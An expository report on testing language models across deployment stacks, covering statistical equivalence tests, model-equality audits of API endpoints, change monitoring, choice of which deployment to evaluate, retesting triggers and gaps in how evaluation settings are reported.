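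In a paired test, the share of questions that change between right and wrong, $d$, replaces $2p(1-p)$ in the formulas. If $d$ is 10%, showing equivalence within three percentage points takes about 950 questions instead of 4,000.

Pairing also helps detect rare faults, but how much it helps depends on the background noise. In the example with 0.8% of requests affected, a paired test needs about 49,000 questions if rounding and sampling change 10% of the results anyway. If the stack is deterministic and nothing else changes, about 2,000 are enough. But a deterministic test would miss a fault that occurs only in the faster, nondeterministic mode.

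When the temperature is above zero, the evaluator can run each question several times on both deployments, average the results for each question and compare the averages. This comparison is impossible if only the total score was recorded, so anyone who may want to compare deployments later should keep the result for every question.

Even with pairing, accuracy misses changes in answer length, refusals and invented details. Finding those requires comparing the answers themselves, but exact matching is too strict. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several API services with greedy decoding and compared the answers with those from their own copies of two models. The answers never matched exactly.

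### Model Equality Testing

A better question is whether two deployments draw their answers from the same probability distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a standard statistical test. Their main version works as follows:

1. Choose 25 prompts. Each contains 100 characters from a Wikipedia article in one of five languages, and the model has to continue the paragraph.
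2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model and about ten from the endpoint. Each answer has up to 50 tokens, at a temperature of 1.
3. For any two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Compare the similarity of answers from the same source with the similarity of answers from different sources.

If $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the trusted copy, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the endpoint, and $k$ is the count of matching tokens, the result is

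$$\text{MMD} = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two from the endpoint agree at 14, and one from each source agree at 11. The result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If both sources had the same distribution, all three averages would be equal apart from chance, and the result would be close to zero.

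To check whether a result of 4 is larger than chance would produce, the evaluator can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the result, repeating this many times with a new split each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a result at least as large as the real one, the evaluator treats the deployments as different.

In simulations, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. The differences included quantization to 8 and 4 bits and a watermark hidden in the text. The test also detected fine-tuning on code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much weaker at telling FP16 from FP32, which is an advantage for most purposes.

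Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of both the full-precision and FP16 versions of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some differences were large, and one provider's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no provider learned of the results before publication.

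A deployment's outputs can differ in distribution without being worse. On a programming test, the distance between two deployments' distributions explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. The paper quotes answers from one flagged provider, which seems to have produced less varied text, repeatedly naming the same publisher and year. A changed sampling setting could explain this as easily as changed weights.

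Passing the test is weak evidence that two deployments match, for the same reason that a non-significant difference in accuracy is. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It warns that a pass does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

### Successors and their blind spots

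Cai and colleagues showed that dilution defeats this test too. They imagined a dishonest provider that answers some requests with the real model and the rest with an 8-bit copy. When the copy answered 20% of requests, the test's power fell to about 5%, which is its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, the power stayed below 20% even when the copy answered every request. This is far lower than the original simulations suggest, which is a reason to check the test's power on the model in question before relying on it.

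*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer from the endpoint for each of 100 prompts. The evaluator generates 100 more answers to each prompt on a trusted local copy of the model, then uses that copy to score every answer by how far down its list of likely tokens the answer's tokens appear. The evaluator then sorts the answers to each prompt by score and records the position of the endpoint's answer among the local ones. If the endpoint and the local copy run the same model, every position is equally likely, so the positions should spread evenly over many prompts. A cluster at one end means that the endpoint's answers are unusually predictable or unusually odd.

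The rank test uses ordinary user questions with no repeats, so a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise the test and answer it with the real model. In the experiments, it did better than the MMD test on three of the four quantized copies that any method could reliably detect. It did not flag the same model running on an A100 chip instead of an A6000. It was also less sensitive than the MMD test to trivial changes. One provider's service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, and the MMD test reported a difference every time. After Zhu, Ye and colleagues restored the space, it reported a difference 21% of the time. However, neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and the rank test works only for models whose weights the evaluator can download.

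Two later methods are cheap enough to run every hour. They compare an endpoint with its own earlier behavior, so they also work for closed models, but they cannot show that the endpoint was correct to begin with.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" and requests one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These values fluctuate slightly between requests, so the method averages ten requests from each period and compares the averages. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. But only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter return log probabilities.

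*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by using prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. With a perfect tie, each token appears half the time at any temperature. Suppose a small change in the model opens a gap of 0.01 between the two logits. At a temperature of 1, the odds stay too close to even for anyone to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the leading token's probability rises from 50% to 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears.

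To find such prompts, the researchers send many very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and every later check takes three answers to each. Three answers to one tied prompt will all match a quarter of the time by chance, so the method averages over several prompts. The search would find nothing on a fully deterministic stack, but any changed token there would show that the stack had changed.

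| Method | Answers from the endpoint per check | What else it needs | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | About 250, of up to 50 tokens | Answers from a trusted copy or an earlier date | Partial substitution, false alarms from formatting |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100, of up to 30 tokens | The weights, and 10,000 local answers | Closed models, most 8-bit copies |
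| Log-probability tracking | 10, of one token | Token probabilities from the API | The 77% of endpoints that return none |
| Tied prompts | 15, of one token | A search for suitable prompts | Endpoints without ties or with hidden reasoning |

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight of them, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. Together AI's public change log confirms one of these: the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. The log-probability method, applied to other endpoints over four months, gave between 0.8 and 2.2 changes a year for six providers. These rates are estimates based on alarms that mostly lack outside confirmation, but they suggest that a test result for a hosted model often goes out of date within a year.

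These monitors are very sensitive to small changes that affect every request, but almost useless for intermittent ones. If 0.8% of requests go astray, a check of 15 requests has only an 11% chance of including at least one of them, and a single odd answer to a tied prompt looks like ordinary variation. The monitors cannot distinguish a harmless new kernel from a damaged model. An evaluator can use them to decide when to repeat a more expensive test, then use a paired comparison with a stated margin to determine whether the change matters.

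### Checks that need the provider's help

With some cooperation from the provider, an evaluator can check individual answers instead of distributions. *DiFR* (2025) proposes that the provider and evaluator use the same random seed. Sampling then becomes nearly deterministic, so a trusted copy of the model should produce almost the same tokens as the endpoint. Few other models would match token by token, though many could produce statistically similar answers.

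Cai and colleagues favour trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can prove to an outsider which program and weights they are running. In their test on an H100 with 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced tokens per second by less than 3% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%. The method requires the provider to offer this proof and somebody to publish the correct fingerprints of the weights and software for comparison.

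Such a proof would expose a provider that swaps in a smaller model. It would not have revealed Anthropic's compiler fault, because the servers were running the weights and code the company meant to deploy. Only testing the model's answers could have shown that the code was wrong.

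## Whether to test the oldest, newest or most representative deployment

There seems to be no published guidance on whether an evaluator who can run only one thorough test should choose the oldest, newest or most representative deployment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. Arguments for each choice therefore have to draw on guidance about related questions, such as how to bring out a model's full capability and when to repeat a test.

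### What the labels mean on each layer

A model can be both old and representative, like the older DeepSeek models that still received the most requests in Li and colleagues' data. A deployment can also be new on one layer and old on another. Microsoft Azure's first gpt-oss-120b endpoint, for example, paired a new model with an old version of vLLM. An evaluator therefore has to define "oldest", "newest" and "most representative" separately for each layer.

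| Layer | Oldest | Newest | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The earliest type of chip that still handles requests | The latest type in service, or about to enter it | All types, in proportion to the requests they handle |
| Engine version | The earliest release that an operator still runs | The latest stable release | All releases, in proportion to their use |
| Model revision | The earliest weights that people still use | The latest weights, including a candidate for release | All revisions, in proportion to their use |

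A new model revision changes the weights, so a test of an old revision measures a different model, whereas new chips and engines change only the deployment stack. It therefore makes sense to choose the revision first and then find out which chips and engines people run it on.

Testing the oldest deployment also requires a cut-off, because although a provider can retire an old server, a downloaded copy of a model can run for as long as somebody keeps a working machine. An evaluator might ignore any stack with less than 1% of traffic, or any engine release that its developers no longer support. It is best to choose the cut-off before testing, so that the evaluator can't move it later to exclude an embarrassing result.

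"Representative" can mean the whole mix of deployments or the single most common one. Combining the most common option on each layer can produce a stack that nobody runs. Suppose a third of requests go to chip X with engine A in FP8, a third to chip X with engine B in BF16, and a third to chip Y with engine A in BF16. Chip X, engine A and BF16 are each used for two-thirds of the requests, but no request uses all three.

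### Four quantities an evaluator might want

Which deployment to test depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose stack $i$ carries share $w_i$ of the traffic, fails at rate $r_i$ and has capability score $s_i$.

| Aim | Quantity | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure (how often users meet a failure) | $\sum_i w_i r_i$ | Every major stack, weighted by traffic |
| Worst-case failure | $\max_i r_i$ | The stack with the highest failure rate |
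| Capability ceiling | $\max_i s_i$ | The stack with the highest score |
| Change over time | $s_c(\text{new model}) - s_c(\text{old model})$ | Both models in one fixed configuration $c$ |

NAAIMES draws part of this distinction when it recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) comes closer to the full list. It separates three kinds of claim and recommends a different setup for each:

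- A claim about capability needs the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. This corresponds to the capability ceiling.
- A comparison between systems needs fixed tasks, scoring and budget, and either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. This corresponds to change over time, with two systems in place of two dates.
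- A claim about safeguards needs the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. This corresponds to the worst case.

The playbook is mainly about harnesses, and it leaves open how to evaluate a model's tendency to misbehave when no one is attacking it. Average exposure matters most for that kind of failure, and OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a way to estimate it. The company takes recent conversations, removes the older model's answer, generates a new one with the model it plans to release, and counts the undesired responses. After release, it can check the forecast against real traffic. The prompts are representative because they come from recent conversations, but the stack is representative only if the company also generates the answers on the same mix of servers that users will reach.

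Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends partly on who chooses the stack. A customer who asks an innocent question usually gets whichever server is free, so the average describes their risk well. Someone who wants help with a crime can try several providers and keep using the most compliant one. If attackers can find and use the weakest stack, its failure rate is the relevant one, even if it handles very little ordinary traffic.

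### An invented example

Suppose one model runs on three stacks. The harmful-answer rate in the table is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the model scores 60 or more on a test of a dangerous capability.

| Stack | Share of traffic | Harmful-answer rate | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 6% | 48 |
| Mainstream | 75% | 2% | 55 |
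| New | 15% | 3% | 61 |
| Weighted average | | 2.55% | 55.2 |

Testing only the mainstream stack gives results close to both averages, but it misses the two facts most likely to change a decision, which are that the model crosses the threshold only on the new stack and fails most often on the old one. Testing only the old stack would reveal the high failure rate but put the model 12 points below the threshold. Testing only the new stack would trigger the extra safeguards but miss that some users have a stack on which the model fails twice as often.

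An average is the wrong quantity to compare with a capability threshold. If every mainstream user moved to the new stack, 90% of traffic would be on a stack that scores 61, but the old stack would still pull the average down to 59.7.

For reducing harm, however, the average can be a better guide than the worst case. If harmful requests are spread across the stacks in the same proportions as other traffic, a million of them produce 25,500 harmful answers, of which 15,000 come from the mainstream stack, 6,000 from the old one and 4,500 from the new one. The old stack produces 24% of the harmful answers with 10% of the traffic. But halving the mainstream stack's rate of harmful answers would prevent 7,500 of them, more than switching off the old stack without replacing it.

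The average rises if attackers favour the old stack. For example, it is 3.7% if 40% of harmful requests go to the old stack, 50% to the mainstream one and 10% to the new one. The weights should therefore be shares of harmful requests. An operator may not know these, and shares of all traffic are only a substitute.

An evaluator who reports the two maximums together, a 6% harmful-answer rate and a score of 61, describes a combination that no stack in the example has. That combination could still be a sensible cautious assumption, since an attacker might ask the old stack the questions that the new one refuses.

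With real data, the threshold result would also be uncertain. If the model answered 500 questions on each stack, the 95% confidence interval for its score would be about 57 to 65 on the new stack and 51 to 59 on the mainstream one. The evaluator could be fairly confident that the score on the mainstream stack is below 60 but could not tell whether the score on the new one is. A cautious developer would add the safeguards unless the score is clearly below the threshold.

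### The case for the newest deployment

The argument for testing the newest deployment has three premises:

1. People will rely on the result for months after the test.
2. By then, more of them will be using the newest stack.
3. The newest stack is likely to show the model's highest capability.

The first premise is usually true. The second is most likely to hold for a hosted model, because the operator decides when to move its traffic. It is less likely to hold for downloaded models, whose users upgrade when they choose. Customers of hosted services don't always switch quickly either, as the continued popularity of the older DeepSeek models shows.

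The third premise is only partly true. A faster chip does not make the same weights more capable if the calculation and settings stay the same, but it can make long attempts practical. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit.

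A cheaper stack can also be more dangerous even if the model scores lower on it. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and an attacker can keep trying until one works, the expected cost of a success is $c/p$. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time on an old stack, but costs $2 and succeeds 4% of the time on a new one. The expected cost of a success is then $200 on the old stack and $50 on the new one. OpenAI recommends considering this cost alongside the success rate where evaluators can measure success over repeated attempts.

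The main objection to testing the newest stack is that it may not work properly yet. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instability at API providers as the biggest source of evaluation errors, particularly for newer models. An evaluator who tests in launch week may measure a fault that the provider corrects a few days later. This is a serious mistake when testing for a dangerous capability, because the low score is reassuring but the repaired service may be more capable.

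New hardware can also encourage operators to run models at lower precision. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) explains that storing a model's numbers in 8 or 4 bits can make it two to four times as fast on chips with circuits for those formats. On other chips, the software silently converts the numbers back to 16 or 32 bits, so the operator saves memory but gains no speed. The newest stack may therefore be the most heavily quantized.

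OpenAI found problems on older hardware, and Anthropic found them on servers it was preparing for a new feature, so a deployment's age is at best a rough guide to its quality. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's best performance has to compare several stacks or explain why one should score highest.

### The case for the oldest deployment

One reason to test the oldest deployment is to keep scores comparable over time. Suppose the model in the example scored 48 on the old stack last year, and its successor scores 63 on the new stack this year, an apparent gain of 15 points. The older model would have scored 61 on the new stack, so only two of those points come from the successor's weights. Testing both models on the old stack would have kept the effect of the stack change out of the comparison.

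The fixed configuration doesn't have to be the oldest one, though, because an evaluator can move to a new configuration and retest the earlier models on it. METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, did this when it expanded its set of tasks and replaced its testing software, and it reported the change, according to OpenAI. Retesting works only while the earlier models are available. If a company is about to retire a closed model, evaluators need to run it on the new configuration first, or they won't be able to use it to compare the old and new results.

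A fixed old configuration can also handicap newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness summarised its earlier work, so an older harness without that feature would understate the model's ability. NAAIMES advises evaluators to always keep the scoring the same, but to base how strictly they standardise prompts and settings on the purpose of the test. By that standard, the old configuration is suitable for measuring what has changed under fixed conditions, but not what the newest model can do.

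The other reason to test old installations is that people still use them. These installations may contain faults that later releases have fixed, and their users may not know that an update exists. Small devices deserve particular attention because few evaluations cover them. Singh and colleagues cite measurements of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, on one NVIDIA board for robots and other embedded devices. Its accuracy varied by up to 4.6 percentage points between five inference programs. The result does not carry over directly to language models, but it shows that a small device can run several inference programs and that accuracy can differ measurably between them.

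One objection is that thoroughly testing a stack with few users may not be worth the effort. In the example, the evaluator learns only by testing that the old stack's users face three times the mainstream failure rate, so that difference can't justify the test in advance. If the old stack had also failed at 2%, the evaluator would have learned nothing new about safety from the same effort. The oldest stack is also not necessarily the worst, so anyone who needs the worst case has to look at other stacks too.

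### The case for the representative deployment

The simplest way to predict what users will experience is to test what they use. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends this for finished products. Evaluators should access the product as its users do and reproduce its tools, filters, memory and saved sessions. The sessions should include realistic pauses, since one of the Claude Code faults described earlier appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

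Averages can hide bad cases. Evaluators can avoid this and keep their results representative by testing each stack separately and applying the traffic weights afterwards. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 harmful requests to divide among the three stacks. The table compares dividing them in proportion to traffic with dividing them equally.

| | In proportion to traffic | Equal division |
|---|---|---|
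| Requests sent to the old stack | 100 | 333 |
| Standard error of the old stack's rate (points) | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Standard error of the weighted average (points) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Dividing the requests equally makes the average slightly less precise but the worst rate much more precise. It also lets the evaluator recalculate the average for a different mix of traffic.

Even an accurate average can hide failures that nobody should accept. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to identify such failures regardless of overall performance, and to have each one fixed and retested. For less serious failures, where no absolute limit is obvious, it suggests comparing the system with an earlier version, a similar product or human performance. An operator could apply both kinds of standard to every stack, so that a good result on the mainstream stack does not compensate for an unacceptable one on another.

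The harder objection is that nobody knows the traffic shares of downloaded weights. A developer can count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a large company, and another may never run. An evaluator can still calculate a range for the average harmful-answer rate. If the old stack in the example carries between 5% and 30% of harmful requests, and the other two stacks split the rest in the same proportion as before, the average lies between about 2.4% and 3.3%. With no information about the shares, it could be anywhere between 2% and 6%. A wide range is less satisfying than 2.55%, but it shows how uncertain the estimate is.

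### A reference deployment with checks on the others

An evaluator can avoid choosing among the three by running the full set of tests on one documented reference deployment, then using smaller equivalence tests to check whether the other stacks behave the same way. The evaluator can apply the reference results to stacks that pass, but needs to evaluate any stack that fails separately, at least on the behaviour that differed.

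The reference method can save a lot of work. Suppose there are five stacks, and a full evaluation takes 100 units of work while an equivalence test takes 10. Fully evaluating all five takes 500 units. Fully evaluating one and running equivalence tests on the other four takes 140 if all four pass. Each stack that fails needs a full evaluation, which adds 100, so the reference method takes less work unless all four fail.

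The equivalence margin should depend on the decision the test informs. In the example, the mainstream stack scores five points below the threshold. If it is the reference, another stack can score a few points higher without crossing the threshold, so the capability margin should be somewhat less than five points to allow for uncertainty. The new stack scores six points higher and would need a full test. The old stack is less capable and raises no concern about the threshold, but its harmful-answer rate is four points higher than the mainstream stack's, so it would fail a safety check with any reasonable margin.

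The savings shrink when failures are rare, because the margin must then be very small to be useful. If two stacks both give harmful answers to 2% of requests, showing that the second stack's rate is at most half a percentage point above the first's takes about 9,700 separate requests on each stack. A paired test needs fewer requests but may still cost more to run than the full capability evaluation, and neither can replace the other.

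The mainstream stack is a natural reference because its results would apply directly to most users. A stable configuration that outsiders can reproduce may be better for comparing models over several years. In either case, the results can be extended to other stacks only if somebody runs the equivalence tests.

### Limiting the number of tests

The number of possible configurations grows quickly. Five types of chip, four engine versions, four number formats and three context limits give $5 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 = 240$ combinations. One way to reduce the number of tests is pairwise coverage, in which every option appears at least once with every option of every other factor. Each test covers one pair of chip and engine, and there are 20 such pairs, so at least 20 tests are necessary. In this example, 20 are also enough.

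| Chip | Engine A | Engine B | Engine C | Engine D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BF16, short | FP16, medium | FP8, long | 4-bit, short |
| 2 | FP16, long | BF16, short | 4-bit, short | FP8, medium |
| 3 | FP8, short | 4-bit, long | BF16, medium | FP16, short |
| 4 | 4-bit, medium | FP8, short | FP16, short | BF16, long |
| 5 | BF16, long | FP16, short | FP8, medium | 4-bit, long |

Every chip and every engine runs all four formats and all three context limits, and every format runs with every context limit. The plan would reveal a fault that always occurs when two particular options are combined, such as engine B crashing with 4-bit weights.

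The 20 tests could miss a fault that occurs only when three particular options are combined. For instance, none of them runs engine A in FP8 on chip 1. They cover 80 of the 248 possible three-option combinations, or about 32%, and covering all 248 would take at least 80 tests. Anthropic's compiler fault depended on a combination of three options, a particular chip, batch size and model configuration.

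Pairwise coverage has other limits. It cannot show the effect of any factor left off the list, such as server load or the length of a pause. A setting may also not do what its label suggests. If chip 2 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, the "4-bit" test on it may actually calculate in 16 bits. And a low score alone is not enough to identify the cause, because two neighbouring tests usually differ in several respects.

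An evaluator who already has a reference deployment can instead change one factor at a time. This takes 13 tests, one of the reference and one of each of the 12 alternatives, and makes it much easier to see which option caused a change. But it covers only 42 of the 95 possible pairs of options, because it never tests two alternatives together. A sensible compromise is to change one factor at a time for thorough comparisons and use the pairwise plan to check quickly for crashes and very low scores.

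Picking the highest score from many configurations also tends to overstate performance. If 20 equally good configurations each have a standard error of two points and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. The highest observed failure rate will also tend to be too high. NAAIMES similarly warns against adjusting prompts or settings on the questions used for the final result. It suggests using two to five items for exploration, then about 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. Choosing a stack because it scored highest is a kind of tuning, so evaluators should run a final test of that stack on new questions.

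### What official rules and company policies require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code for meeting the duties of the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists factors that a risk assessment should consider, including the system around the model, other software and the computing resources available at inference. These cover much of the deployment stack in general terms, but the code does not specify which chip or engine to test.

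The Code's requirements for model testing focus on bringing out the model's abilities. The relevant appendix, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model, and gives computing time, rate limits, tools and fine-tuning as examples of things to adapt. According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the methods must match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the developer expects people to use it.

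Those two conditions can require different configurations, so meeting both may take two tests. The expected context is close to the representative deployment, while a skilled attacker may use a better harness or a larger budget than ordinary customers. An attacker who has the weights can also run the model on stacks that the developer doesn't offer.

The company policies that METR compares mostly favour measuring the upper limit of what a model can do. When METR did its survey in December 2025, 12 companies had published such policies, and seven of these covered capability elicitation, which means trying to bring out what a model can do.

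- OpenAI's policy calls for the highest-capability tier of system settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what people may achieve in practice.
- Google DeepMind's policy aims to equip the model in a way that reflects the systems people are likely to build with it.
- Meta's policy considers the planned form of release, the tools an attacker might use and the money an attacker might have.
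- Microsoft's policy scales the effort to the resources of the people who might misuse the model.
- Amazon's policy calls for "maximal capability evaluations".

None of the passages on elicitation that METR quotes specifies a chip type, engine version or number format. OpenAI's "highest-capability tier" could reasonably include the least compressed version and the longest context window, but the quoted wording leaves this unclear. A developer could follow the policy conscientiously and still test on a research cluster whose software differs from that on the public servers.

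The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends simulating the people in the risk scenario realistically, so that a test about a beginner uses a beginner's prompts. The same reasoning can apply to the stack. A beginner will probably use a popular service with its default settings, while a well-funded group could choose the hardware, engine and precision that work best.

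### When to test again

In existing rules, the triggers for retesting are mostly signs that a model has become more capable. The table combines triggers that METR quotes with those in the AI Security Institute's guidance.

| Organisation | Reasons to test or assess again |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Points defined by time, training stage, computing power, user access or new abilities to act |
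| OpenAI | A significant change in deployment, such as fine-tuning access, release of the weights or major new features |
| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance |
| Amazon | Major updates that could meaningfully increase capability |
| Microsoft | At least every six months for a first assessment, followed by deeper tests of models with frontier capabilities |
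| AI Security Institute | New tools, fine-tuning or longer context windows, and outside developments such as better agent software |

Some of these conditions could cover a change to the stack, especially OpenAI's reference to deployment conditions. But none explicitly covers a new type of chip, a new engine release or lower precision. An engine update that weakened refusals without making the model more capable could therefore go into use without a new safety test.

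A fixed schedule would not fill this gap on its own. Chauvin and colleagues' two monitoring methods suggested between about 0.8 and 2.4 lasting changes a year for the average endpoint. If changes arrive at random, the chance of at least one within $t$ years is

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of changes per year. Over six months, this gives a chance of 33% at the lower rate and 70% at the higher one.

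It would therefore be reasonable to add stack changes to the list of triggers. An operator can compare a new chip, engine version or number format with the reference before using it to serve traffic. Outside evaluators have to rely on announcements, user complaints and the monitoring methods described earlier. A change to the chat template, system prompt or safeguards also calls for new refusal tests, even if the model and hardware stay the same.

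Not every trigger justifies a full evaluation. The AI Security Institute describes three levels of testing for new models. It starts with automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, it spends another one to two weeks on more manual testing. Serious concerns lead to expert work that can take several weeks. An operator could treat an engine update the same way, starting with a short comparison and going further only if the results differ. The institute notes that automated tests can miss problems that deeper ones would find, so a developer close to a dangerous-capability threshold should be quicker to move up a level.

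When traffic shifts between stacks, the evaluator may not need to run new tests, provided that they kept separate results for each stack and the stacks have not changed. If the old stack's share in the example falls from 10% to 2% and those users move to the mainstream stack, the average harmful-answer rate falls from 2.55% to 2.23%. The worst-case rate stays at 6% as long as anyone can still reach the old stack.

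## How evaluation configurations are reported

Evaluators need a record of the stack used for the last test to tell whether it has changed since. Pape and colleagues examined how often researchers leave such a record. They collected more than 35,000 papers accepted between 2023 and 2025 at five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL and EMNLP). After a keyword search, they used a language model to identify 9,018 papers whose authors had run open-weight text models themselves, then to search those papers for the names of inference engines and links to code. They checked random samples of the model's results by hand.

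| Papers | Number | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| No link to code | 2,257 | 820 (36%) name the engine in the text |
| GitHub repository deleted, empty or without code | 460 | 180 (39%) name the engine in the text |
| GitHub repository with code | 5,638 | 3,860 list the software they depend on, 1,778 do not |
| Link to another site | 663 | Software lists not checked |

Pape and colleagues report that about 63% of 6,098 GitHub repositories have a software list, but 460 of those repositories contain no code. Among those with code, the share is 68%.

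They conclude that researchers rarely report the specific inference stack. The evidence on whether papers name the engine is narrower, because the published results cover only the 2,717 papers in the first two rows, of which 1,000 (37%) name one. The overall share would be 11% if none of the other 6,301 papers named an engine, and 81% if all of them did. The 37% may not hold for those papers, since authors who publish code may be more careful in general, or may leave the engine out of the text because the code shows it.

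A paper or its code can identify the inference engine without specifying the whole stack. A paper that names vLLM without a version leaves open which defaults applied. A software list often has the same gap, because a line that reads only "vllm" installs whichever release is current that day. Pape and colleagues treat such a list as a sign that researchers meant their work to be repeatable, but accept that it does not guarantee an exact rerun. These lists also don't normally include the chip, the batch size or the options used to launch the engine. A repository without a list may still reveal the engine, since the code has to call it by name.

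### Missing settings in public results

The survey covers only research papers and locally run models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 public results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, it checked whether the record included the temperature and the output limit. For agent tests, it also checked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent.

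Of the 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one of these fields. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Evaluators can usually set both, so provider secrecy cannot explain most of these gaps. None of the agent tests had a recorded plan or limits.

Developers' own results had the least complete records. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outside organisation had reported, the outside organisations' records contained 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers' records contained 0.0%. The 0.0% figure may partly reflect how Reuel and colleagues gathered the data, which came from automatic converters, leaderboards and volunteers. For example, a developer may have given the temperature in a footnote that nobody copied into the database. Readers who rely on the database would still lack that information.

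Even a record with all of these fields could leave out most of the stack, since the check does not cover seeds or hardware. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a public collection of nearly 230,000 evaluation runs, about 99% of which do not identify the platform that ran the model. Some of the remaining entries are vague, with 30 runs listing only the router OpenRouter and 20 listing only "Local".

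When reports omit evaluation settings, it is hard to explain why their scores disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of those differences are probably noise, because the 5% threshold is the same for small and large tests.

Anthropic reported that the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with an uncertainty of three points. Both used the same benchmark, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. Epoch AI suspects different settings but cannot identify them, because organisations often don't report the prompt and temperature. The gap may be unusual, since Epoch AI's newsletter post on benchmarking, which covers newer models,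 found that developers' scores on this test match independent runs.

### What a useful report contains

Evaluators can report more when they control more of the stack. The table follows Pape and colleagues' recommendations for the three kinds of access.

| | Self-hosted model | Managed endpoint | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact weights file and precision | Exact model name, and any revision the provider gives | Model and provider that answered each request, where available |
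| Software | Engine, version and optimizations | Any system fingerprint | Router, API version and routing policy |
| Settings | Decoding settings and chat template | Every API setting | Every setting sent, and the metadata that came back |
| Hardware | Chips | Usually hidden | Usually hidden |
| Other | A container or a list of exact software versions, if possible | Date of the test | Whether retries and fallbacks were on |

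A system fingerprint is an identifier that a provider returns with each answer and updates whenever it changes the system behind the endpoint. Pape and colleagues recommend repeating important tests of managed endpoints, and describing a result as time-dependent when a router does not let the evaluator fix the route or the model revision. They also ask leaderboard operators to run models on both a reference engine and a fast one where feasible, and to publish the difference. The difference would give readers a rough idea of how much the engine matters for a particular test, even if they use neither engine.

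Other guidance adds fields for the layers above the endpoint. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators report the reasoning effort, whether safeguards were on and why, and any attempt to get around them. It also recommends keeping the complete logs and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the test code. For third-party evaluations, OpenAI recommends reporting the claim being tested and the budget, including turns, tokens, retries, time allowed and cost.

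If a language model grades the answers, its configuration belongs in the report too, because the grader runs on its own stack. Pape and colleagues report the configuration of the model that classified the papers in their survey, a 4-bit AWQ copy of Qwen3-235B run on vLLM 0.13.0 with greedy decoding.

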